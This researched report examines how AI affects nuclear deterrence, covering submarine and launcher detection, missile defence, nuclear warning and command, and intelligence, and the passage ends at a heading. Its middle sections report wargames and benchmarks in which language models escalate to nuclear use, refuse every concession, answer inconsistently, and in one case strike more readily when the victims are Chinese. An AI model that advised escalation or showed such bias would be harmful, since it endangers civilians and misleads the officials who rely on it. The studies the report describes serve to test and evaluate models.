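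Mobile launchers are therefore more exposed than submarines, especially in their peacetime garrisons. Once they have dispersed, the defender's cheap countermeasures still seem good enough to save some of them. MacDonald's thesis predates the latest advances in AI, which make its assumptions about recognising vehicles less certain, but better recognition doesn't help against a launcher inside a mountain.

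### Finding every submarine, and missile defence as a backstop

If a state has ten submarines at sea and an attacker finds each with 90% probability, independently of the others, the chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For a 95% chance of finding all ten, the attacker would need to find each with about 99.5% probability.

Missile defence changes this calculation because it could stop missiles from the submarines that the attacker misses. Suppose the attacker sinks every submarine it finds, and each one it misses fires 16 missiles. If the defence stops each missile independently with probability d, the chance that no missile gets through is (0.9 + 0.1d¹⁶)¹⁰.

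| Chance of stopping each missile | Chance that no missile gets through |
|---|---|
| No defence | 35% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 56% |
| 99% | 86% |

A defence that stops nine missiles in ten barely improves the odds of stopping every missile, since a single surviving submarine can fire 16. It would be much more useful to a leader prepared to lose one or two cities, because on average fewer than two of the 16 missiles would get through.

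The United States is planning Golden Dome, a national missile defence that President Trump ordered in January 2025. It is to include orbiting interceptors that would hit missiles while their engines are still burning. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, modelled how many interceptors the system would need. An interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by the time available, which is the missile's burn time minus the time it takes to detect the launch and release the interceptor. Russia's Topol missile burns for about 180 seconds. If detection and release take 45 seconds, an interceptor travelling at 4 km per second can reach it from 540 km away.

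AI could help by making the release faster. Cutting the release time from 45 seconds to 15 would extend the reach to 660 km. Since the area covered grows with the square of the reach, the system would need about a third fewer interceptors to stop missiles fired from a small area. Stein and colleagues point out that this would leave almost no time for a human decision, and that the system might attack a peaceful space launch. The rival could also more than cancel this gain by building missiles that burned for only 100 seconds, which the physicist Richard Garwin considered feasible in 1990. With a 45-second release, the reach would then shrink to 220 km and the system would need about six times as many interceptors.

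Stein and colleagues estimate that a constellation would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat, and would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. These figures assume one interceptor per missile, so a second shot would double them. About a fifth of the satellites would need replacing every year. Stein and colleagues conclude that Russia and China could easily find ways around the system.

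The case against a shield that could stop a full Russian attack is strong. After a first strike, the defence would face far fewer missiles, but the attacker couldn't be sure how many until the strike was over. Rivals will probably plan for the worst and may build more missiles whether or not Golden Dome works.

### Observations that would settle the dispute

The best test of whether AI can expose submarines would be for a navy to search for its own. The searchers would not know how many boats were at sea or where, and the boats would patrol at their normal depth and speed and use decoys. If a network tracked all of them for several weeks with few false alarms, Sanchez and Stefanick would be wrong. Detecting one submarine once would show very little, especially if it was moving fast near the surface.

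A navy that passed this test would almost certainly keep the result secret, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs. Stefanick argues that an ocean-wide sensor network would be too large to hide. If no such network appears in the Atlantic or Pacific, American submarines are probably still safe. Better software on existing arrays would leave no visible trace, but navies might change their behavior because of it. The United States now sends its missile submarines on patrol largely without escorts. If it began to surround them with escorts and decoys in the open ocean, or moved warheads from submarines to other weapons, that would suggest it had lost confidence that its submarines could stay hidden.

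A state could test its ability to track mobile launchers by sending its own launchers and decoys into ordinary traffic and checking whether its satellites can follow the right vehicles for days, despite tunnels and jamming. Outsiders can count radar satellites and calculate how often they pass over the same place. Gaps of only a few minutes between passes across all of China and Russia would remove one of the defender's main advantages, but launchers could still hide in tunnels.

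Stopping a salvo of fast-burning missiles, launched together from one place without advance notice to the operators, would be much stronger evidence that a missile defence works than a single interception. A defence that stopped nearly all of them would make a disarming strike more plausible, even if the attacker's sensors still missed a submarine.

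## Whether AI makes nuclear warning and command more reliable

A hidden missile deters nobody unless its owner can detect an attack and get an order to the crew. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems must make both possible without ever causing a mistaken launch. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of US NC3 modernisation, calls this the "always/never rule", meaning that the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise. Reducing one kind of failure can increase the other, since a system that reacts to fainter signs of attack will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. AI would make NC3 more reliable only if it reduced one kind of failure without increasing the other.

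### From sensor to launch order

Hays follows a hypothetical Russian attack through the American warning and command system, from the first sensor reading to the launch order. AI could help at every step, though more at some than at others.

Infrared satellites would probably detect a missile first, by its hot exhaust, and ground radars would pick it up later, once it rose above their horizon. Software has helped with detection since the 1950s, when the SAGE air defence network used large computers to turn radar data into aircraft tracks. By the 1970s, software could pick out a missile's exhaust from the background in satellite data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a program that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks. AI could also compare a suspected launch with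 infrared recordings of earlier ones, or flag odd sensor readings that look like a fault. But it could also raise false alarms or miss real attacks. In *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Mennesson and Harjani (2025) worry that software could mistake space debris or a routine rocket launch for an attack. A filter strict enough to reject all debris might also reject a new type of missile.

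Officers then assess whether the signals amount to an attack. The United States wants evidence from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar, an approach specialists call dual phenomenology. AI could combine this evidence much faster than people can. In September 2026, a Pentagon office asked companies for software that would merge radar, satellite images, video and intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of receiving the data. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the software as a tool for missile defence. But a single score can hide the fact that all the evidence came from one faulty source. Hays adds that new constellations of cheaper satellites will supply much more data but lack the strict certification the government requires for NC3, and nobody has settled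 how much weight their data should carry.

If the warning looks serious, the Pentagon's command centre connects the president with the defence secretary and senior commanders in a series of conference calls. The early ones assess the warning, later ones coordinate a response, and the last ones oversee the sending of orders. Hays thinks clearer warning data could leave time for more people to join these calls and talk for longer. However, software that sorts information for leaders also influences what they think is happening. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists. It reports a further worry that AI might leave less time to decide, because fast analysis encourages people to decide fast. The participants also pointed out that governments could gain time without AI, for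 instance by changing their nuclear doctrine.

The president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, choosing from plans that the military has prepared in advance or adapted to the crisis. AI could help planners adapt them more quickly and find options that people had overlooked. But it could also present its ranking of the options as so certain that a president with six minutes left to decide would treat the top one as an instruction.

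Authentication proves a launch order is genuine. The president reads codes from a card, and the command centre turns the decision into a short encrypted order called an Emergency Action Message. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must independently confirm it. Most American nuclear weapons also have electronic locks. AI could look for signs of a forged order or a tampered lock, but speed helps very little here. Designers made the locks slow to give people a last chance to catch a mistake, and Hays warns that software built for speed could remove that delay.

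The last step is to transmit the order, which goes out by several routes at once, including satellites and very-low-frequency radio, which can reach submerged submarines. AI could detect jamming and redirect messages faster than human operators. But Hays warns that a network that keeps rearranging itself might leave out someone who was supposed to take part, which would shift authority without anyone having decided to do so.

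AI looks most useful for detecting launches and delivering messages, because engineers can measure whether the software succeeds at these tasks. They have no comparable way to measure whether it helped a president make a good decision.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a very accurate warning system can produce alarms that are mostly false, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about once in 27 years. If p is the daily chance of attack, d the chance of detecting it and f the daily chance of a false alarm, the chance that an alarm means a real attack is

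P = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

With these figures, P is about 1%. The table shows how P changes with better software or a second sensor. In the rows with two sensors, officers count an alarm only if both sensors raise one on the same day.

| Warning system | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% |
| One sensor with ten times fewer false alarms | 9% |
| Two sensors of the original quality, fully independent | 99% |
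| Two sensors that share 1% of their false alarms | 49% |
| Two sensors that share 10% of their false alarms | 9% |
| Two sensors that share all their false alarms | 1% |

Adding a second sensor of the original quality helps far more than a tenfold improvement in the first, because independent false alarms from the two would coincide on only one day in 100 million. But if just one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, the second sensor helps no more than the tenfold improvement.

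AI could easily introduce a shared cause of false alarms. If the same model interprets both the infrared and the radar data, one error could make the same false attack appear in both. Two different models might also fail together if their developers trained them on the same simulations. Dual phenomenology protects against a fault in a sensor, but not against a fault in the software that processes the data afterwards. American warning computers have already failed while the satellites and radars were working properly, in the training-tape incident of 1979 and again in 1980 because of a faulty chip. AI is therefore safer if each type of sensor has a separately developed model and officers can still look at the sensor data without any AI in between.

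Requiring two alarms lowers the chance of detecting a real attack from 99% to about 98%. That matters much less to a country with submarines safely at sea than to one that relies on launch on warning.

The likelihood that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. In a severe crisis, the chance of attack might rise to one in 1,000 per day, and an alarm from the single original sensor would then be real about 91% of the time. Leaders would be right to take it more seriously, but about one alarm in 11 would still be false, and leaders would be most likely to act on a false alarm during a crisis.

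It would be very hard to prove that AI had reduced false alarms as much as its makers hoped. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000 days, an observer would need about 300,000 days without a false alarm, or more than 800 years. Engineers can test the software faster by running old sensor recordings through it, but the recordings contain only the kinds of fault that have already happened.

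### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning at its highest level of reliability. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He had no authority to launch anything, but Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to act on his report. Petrov reasoned that a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't trust Oko, which was new. Soviet radars then detected no missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile exhaust.

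*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites the incident as an example of the danger of relying on immature automation. This is fair, but Oko was only partly automated and had nothing like modern machine learning, so the incident doesn't show that AI would have made the same mistake. A model trained on many recordings of sunlit clouds might have rejected the signal before Petrov saw it.

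Petrov had an idea of what a first strike ought to look like, which the satellite data couldn't give him. Programmers could build the same idea into software, for example by having it treat any attack of fewer than 50 missiles as doubtful. But an enemy who discovered this rule could exploit it by firing only five missiles at the country's leaders. Petrov's reasoning had the same weakness, and he later admitted that he had been far from certain. His decision shows that a person can catch a machine's error, but one case is very little evidence of how often people will.

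### Training without examples

Machine learning finds patterns in examples, but there has never been a nuclear missile attack to learn from. The only nuclear attacks, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, came from aircraft. Su and colleagues note that nuclear crises have also been relatively rare. Mennesson and Harjani point out that secrecy makes the shortage worse, because governments are reluctant to share what data they have.

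Warning satellites have detected decades of missile tests and space launches, as well as many conventional missiles fired in wars. AI can learn from these to recognise a missile launch and estimate where the missile is going. But it has no real cases from which to learn whether a launch is the start of a nuclear war. That depends on the attacker's intentions and often on what the missile is carrying.

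Developers can fill the gap with simulated attacks, but these include only what they have imagined. America's early-warning radars, for instance, mostly cover the northern approaches, because the shortest routes from Russia pass over the Arctic. Hays writes that the country is more exposed to the south, and that in 2021 China tested a weapon that could exploit this by travelling partway around the Earth in orbit. A model trained only on simulated attacks over the Arctic might not recognise one from the south. An enemy could also tamper with the training data, as Russia tries to do in Hays's scenario.

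Another approach is to train AI on normal sensor readings and have it flag anything unusual. This works without examples of attacks and is a good way to find faulty equipment. But a new kind of fault and a new kind of attack both look unusual, so a person would still have to decide which had occurred.

### When people defer to the machine

Human review protects against a false alarm only if the reviewer is willing to overrule the software, and automation bias makes reviewers less willing to do so. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the software didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow its incorrect recommendations.

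In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for those without one. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about two times in three, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

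In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to military work, identifying aircraft with and without advice. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short training course could make officers worse at judging AI's advice, although ordinary adults with nothing at stake may not behave like officers in a warning centre.

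Hays argues that human oversight often fails under time pressure. He compares the risk to the 1988 incident in which the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking plane might. The case strongly supports the claim that people make terrible mistakes when rushed, but it is poor evidence of automation bias because the crew would have done better to rely on the system's data.

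Experiments on students and the general public probably exaggerate the problem for nuclear officers, who train constantly and know about past false alarms. But better software could make the problem worse. The sensor in the earlier example raises a false alarm once in 27 years, so an officer might see one during a career. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, hardly any officer would ever see one. Workshop participants quoted by the Federation of American Scientists also feared that people would lose the skill to judge the data themselves. Frequent exercises with planted errors could help with both problems, especially if officers had to record their own judgment before seeing the software's output.

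### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system partly automated the order to retaliate. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system but built one that left the final decision to people. The leadership could activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker would decide whether to fire special command rockets. These would fly over the country, transmitting launch orders to the nuclear missiles below.

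Accounts differ, but Hoffman writes that Perimeter entered service in 1985. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was still on duty. How much of it is automatic today is not publicly known.

Perimeter, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, relied on fixed rules, physical sensors and radio links, though people often cite it as an early example of AI control over nuclear weapons. The false alarm of 1983 would not have been enough to trigger it, because it required actual nuclear explosions and not just a warning of missiles. It was meant partly to make crises safer, because Soviet leaders who doubted a warning could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they were killed.

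Perimeter therefore shows that automation can, at least in principle, reduce the pressure to launch on warning, but it is weak evidence on whether modern AI could do so safely. Perimeter had to detect nuclear explosions, which produce light, radiation and shock waves that are hard to mistake for anything else. The system that Lowther and McGiffin propose for the United States would have to recognise an attack and match a response to it. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it couldn't deter American leaders, though it could reassure Soviet ones.

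### What is in use now

Whether AI is already part of NC3 depends on what counts as AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States uses "classic AI", software that follows rules written by programmers, to combine early-warning data from several command centres. Mennesson and Harjani reserve the term for systems that learn from large amounts of data. There is much less public evidence of AI in NC3 under that narrower definition. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems.

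Hays found in January 2026 that US Strategic Command, which would carry out a nuclear strike, had begun to explore how AI could speed up human decisions. But the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the most critical parts of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system. Much of that system is also too old to run modern AI, which gives the government some time to decide where AI belongs before it designs the replacements.

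Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were a low priority for the Pentagon, but said that work on protecting NC3 from cyberattack continued. That September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers, published a more urgent assessment, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. It describes AI as already being integrated into nuclear systems without adequate safeguards. The two assessments are compatible, because the Pentagon can still do a good deal of work on something it treats as a low priority.

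AI's output may also reach nuclear officers indirectly. Hays notes that America's upgraded early-warning radars serve missile defence as well as nuclear warning. The software that the Pentagon requested in September is supposed to support both automated systems and human analysts. If its alerts were later passed to officers who assess nuclear attacks, AI would enter the warning process without a separate decision to put it there. Shanahan worries that an error could then spread from one connected system to another before anyone noticed.

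Much less is known about China. It is building a network of warning satellites and radars, including some designed to detect stealth aircraft. Su and colleagues report that regional command posts are thought to collect and analyse the data. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile forces, said in 2020 that China could respond to a nuclear attack "within a few minutes", before the enemy's weapons landed. Su and colleagues found no direct link between AI and these efforts. Chinese experts discuss using AI to improve situational awareness, but some are wary. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai-based specialist in technology and security, has warned that officials may doubt an AI system's conclusions in an emergency if they can't see how it reached them.

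Evidence on Russia is even thinner, and it covers attitudes rather than the systems Russia has installed. Western studies cited by Su and colleagues suggest that Russian experts broadly agree on keeping people at the centre of nuclear decisions, and that this fits the military's near-term thinking.

This secrecy is dangerous. Participants in the American workshop feared that governments would assume the worst about their rivals, for example that a rival had connected its warning sensors to an automatic launch system. A country that believed this would have to worry about its rival's false alarms as well as its own.

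## Whether AI advice and automated threats push crises toward nuclear use

Leaders who believe a warning still have to decide how to respond, and AI could affect that decision in two ways. Officials might ask a general-purpose model for advice, and its answers might lean towards nuclear threats or nuclear use. A government might also hand the launch decision to a machine so that rivals take its threats more seriously. Researchers have studied the first possibility by having models play crisis games and answer test questions, and the second by surveying politicians and the public.

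The first experiments on models date from 2024. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) had AI agents run invented countries in a wargame. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models in that game could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed.

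### Twenty-one simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a much more elaborate game in which models led two rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do (the signal) and chose what to do (the action), which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender, through diplomatic pressure and conventional war, to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions.

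In every game, at least one side sent a nuclear signal, such as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In 95% of games, at least one side crossed the tactical threshold, the level at which a state fires a tactical nuclear weapon at a military target. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical threshold | Threat to destroy cities | All-out nuclear war |
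|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These figures overstate actual nuclear use. A threat to destroy cities ranks above a tactical strike on the escalation ladder, so a model that only made the threat still counts as having crossed the tactical threshold. The differences between models are also less certain than they look, because each percentage is based on 14 appearances. Claude crossed the tactical threshold 12 times and GPT-5.2 nine times, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

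Of the three all-out attacks, only Gemini's was deliberate. The other two came from a feature Payne added to simulate accidents. Whenever a model made a nuclear-level move, there was a 5–15% chance that the game would raise it by one to three rungs, without telling the opponent that the increase was accidental. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in another, and accidents turned both into all-out war. At a 10% risk per turn, ten turns of nuclear-level moves produce at least one accident about 65% of the time, so repeatedly stopping just below the top rung still carries a substantial risk of all-out war.

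### Deadlines and the refusal to concede

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games, it crossed the tactical threshold one time in six and lost all four of its games against other models. With deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, it crossed the threshold in all eight games and won six. Payne suspects that its training, in which people rated its answers, made it reluctant to escalate but didn't rule escalation out, so the prospect of certain defeat could overcome that reluctance. He acknowledges that he can't prove this from outside OpenAI.

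The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the deadline may not be the only cause. Payne notes that only certain scenarios had deadlines. Some of those also had higher stakes. In one, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. In another, defeat meant the end of the regime.

A fixed last turn is also artificial, because a real leader who used a nuclear weapon would then have to deal with the enemy's response. In a contest over mineral deposits, the side holding more territory after 15 turns won everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn, reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

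Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest choice any model made was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. Above the tactical threshold, the figure was 14% or 18%, depending on which of Payne's two counts one uses.

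The game's rules probably explain much of this. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that got far enough ahead in territory won outright. If one side launched a major conventional assault (80 on the ladder) while the other proposed a ceasefire (−15), the gap was 95 in the attacker's favor. If both launched the assault, the gap was zero. Deaths did not affect who won. The briefings also encouraged escalation, since several included warnings that a state that backed down would lose its allies or encourage new challengers.

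But GPT-5.2 held back in the open-ended games under the same scoring, and kept losing, so the rules didn't dictate what the models did. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a fierce border dispute and at first avoided war. It concludes that nobody yet knows the answer to the question in its title. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, praises Payne's design but is cautious about the sweeping conclusions that others have drawn from it.

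The forecasting results may be the most useful for anyone considering AI as an adviser. Claude predicted its opponents' moves most accurately, missing by an average of 85 points on the ladder. Yet in one game with a 12-turn deadline, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakness. Claude predicted a nuclear test or something similar, but GPT-5.2 threatened its cities and won. Peters's proposal to have AI estimate how China would react to an American attack has the same problem, because a forecaster that is right most of the time can still miss the moment when a cautious opponent stops being cautious.

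### One question, five answers

Jensen and colleagues asked standalone questions instead of running an interactive game, so that they could ask many more questions and repeat each one. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concerned nuclear escalation and the rest arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country making the decision and added sentences that changed the framing, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents the benchmark as a way to examine models before governments use them to inform real decisions.

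In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers. Both ERNIE and GLM are Chinese, so a model's country of origin explains little of the variation. Nearly all of the nuclear recommendations were for threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

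These results seem hard to reconcile with Payne's, especially since GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Part of the gap arises because Payne counts a game if a model crossed the threshold even once, and his games lasted 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 28% of 16-turn games. The rest probably comes from Payne's scoring, from opponents who escalated first, and from his counting threats against cities as crossings of the tactical threshold.

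How often the models chose nuclear options depended more on which country was deciding than on how the crisis was framed. On average across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when North Korea was deciding and about 10% when the United States was. Some of this difference may be sensible, since nuclear states have different doctrines. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a clear effect on only three models, and the largest increase was about 8 percentage points.

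The models often gave different answers to the same prompt, which should worry anyone who wants AI advice. A model's five answers all matched on only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this inconsistency arose because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows a fair amount of randomness. A less random setting would probably produce more agreement, though not necessarily better advice.

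If a model recommended a nuclear threat one time in five during a crisis, an official who asked once would have a 20% chance of getting that recommendation. An official who asked five times would have a 67% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Someone who already favoured a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model recommended one, then show only that answer to the president, who would have no way of knowing that the other answers had been different.

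Asking five times and taking the majority answer would help in this case, since three or more answers would recommend the threat only about 6% of the time. It wouldn't help if the model were evenly split, and a model can be consistently wrong. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Human advisers are inconsistent too, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. But a president can ask a general why they changed their mind, while a model that answers the same question afresh has no record of its earlier answer and so can't explain the change.

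Five fixed options also leave out much of what a real adviser would suggest. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "none of the above" added, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all topics, they tended to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, for example by proposing diplomacy backed by pressure.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

A state could also use automation to make its nuclear threats more believable. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window has an advantage, because only the other driver can now prevent the crash. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that an automated launch system works in much the same way. A leader can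 always back down at the last moment because firing would be suicidal, but a computer won't take this into account unless someone has programmed it to.

The logic is easy to write down. State A invades a small neighbour and threatens state B with a nuclear attack if B intervenes. Let L be B's loss from abandoning the neighbour, N its loss from a nuclear attack, and p the probability that A fires if B intervenes. If the intervention would otherwise succeed at little cost, B does better to stay out when

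p > L/N

If a nuclear attack would be 20 times as bad for B as abandoning the neighbour, B should stay out once p is above 5%. B might estimate p at 2% if A's leader controls the launch and at 50% if a computer does. To gain this advantage, A accepts the risk that a false alarm will set off the system. A would use automation to protect a conquest, whereas the Soviet Union built Perimeter to ensure retaliation.

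Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with surveys of the British public and members of parliament (MPs). Respondents read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin then threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected NATO's attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

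The researchers surveyed 800 citizens in 2023, about 1,060 more in 2024, and 117 MPs in October 2024. In the first survey, people who read about the automated threat put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack 12 percentage points higher than those who read about the human-controlled one. Schwartz and Horowitz's 2026 article puts the effect on the public at just over 13 points. MPs were nine points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated.

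However, the MPs did not find the automated threat more believable. On average, they put the probability of a nuclear attack at 39.1% when the threat was automated and 38.5% when Putin kept control, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because p hardly changed, they had no more reason to back down under the formula. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine that nobody could bargain with. MPs might also have expected voters to forgive a retreat more readily if the threat was unprecedented. Both explanations are plausible, but they differ from the commitment logic that the experiment was designed to test.

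The nine-point effect amounts to about ten of the 117 MPs, and its importance depends on the measure used. Compared with a vague threat that didn't mention nuclear weapons, the automated threat cut the share of MPs who supported intervening by 13 points, and automation seems to account for about two-thirds of that. On the full seven-point scale, automation accounts for only about a third of the change, and the rest comes from making the nuclear threat explicit. In the second public survey, which dropped a sentence stressing that a computer would have the final say, automation still made the threat more believable but no longer had a statistically clear effect on people's willingness to back down.

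The scenario also assumed that Russia could prove its system exists and is switched on, which is the hardest part of such a threat. A government is very unlikely to show its enemies the code, and if automated threats work, it has a reason to claim to have a system it hasn't built. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a claim can work even if the other side isn't certain it is true, and the earlier example supports them. If B thinks there is a one-in-four chance that A's claim is true, it should put p at 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 2%, or 14%, which is still well above 5%. B could respond by publicly committing itself to intervene, as Schwartz and Horowitz suggest, but then both sides would have given up their ability to back down.

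Programmers could have written a simple rule for automatic nuclear launch decades ago, so AI's main contribution may be to make a government's claim to have such a system sound plausible. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders would refuse to give up control, and they favour a ban on automated launch. They think a government would be most tempted to automate if it were losing a conventional war or feared an attack on its leadership.

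### Real advisers, real leaders and newer models

None of these experiments tested how a leader acts on a model's advice. In Payne's games, models played the leaders, and in the benchmark nobody had to act on the answers. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information during a crisis. That could happen even if a model never recommended a nuclear threat, so tests of models alone would miss it. A better experiment would put experienced officials through the same crisis with AI advice, human advice or neither, and compare what they did. Jensen and colleagues also want researchers to study how people and models make such decisions together.

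People use nuclear weapons in games too. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames in which Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues gave some groups of officers, officials and academics a way to hack their opponent's nuclear command. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. No government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so games probably make people more willing to use them, perhaps because they know that nobody will die. The same may be true of models. If so, Payne's rates are a poor guide to how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis.

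Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames are useful for exposing a model's failures but can't show that the model is safe to rely on. This seems right, because Payne's games show that some combinations of rules, briefings and deadlines lead current types of model to use nuclear weapons, but nobody knows how closely a real crisis would resemble those combinations. The surveys of MPs have a similar limit, because answering a questionnaire about an invasion of Estonia is very different from having to respond to one as prime minister.

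Newer models may behave differently, but the studies from 2024 to 2026 show no clear trend because their formats differ too much to compare. Running new models through an old test would allow a better comparison, and Jensen and colleagues have made this easier by publishing their scenarios and prompts.

An informal test of more recent models suggests that results may not carry over from one model to another, even within the same family. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) gave models a scenario in which an enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 civilians, and destroying it would kill 1,000 civilians on the enemy's side. Despite the title, the scenario involved no nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the people living around the battery were Chinese, and in none when they were American. Fitoussi did not find this pattern in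 Claude Opus 5.5, and found only a weaker version in Claude Haiku 5.5.

He also had Sonnet play both sides of the same confrontation. It struck China 10 times out of 12 when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China. An American planner who used this model to play the Chinese leadership might wrongly conclude that China would hold back. Officials would therefore have to test the exact version they meant to use, and retest after every upgrade. The Pentagon's order to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release leaves little time for this testing.

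## How much AI adds to intelligence collection and analysis

An American planner who asks a model how Beijing would react to an attack will get a better answer if the CIA knows what China's leaders are thinking. Intelligence services try to find this out through the intelligence cycle. Officials decide what they need to know (tasking), then agencies gather information (collection), turn it into a usable form (processing), work out what it means (analysis) and pass the result to decision-makers (delivery). Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen write in *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, that American agencies have relied on this cycle for more than 80 years. AI helps with every step, but much more with processing than with the others.

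### From question to answer

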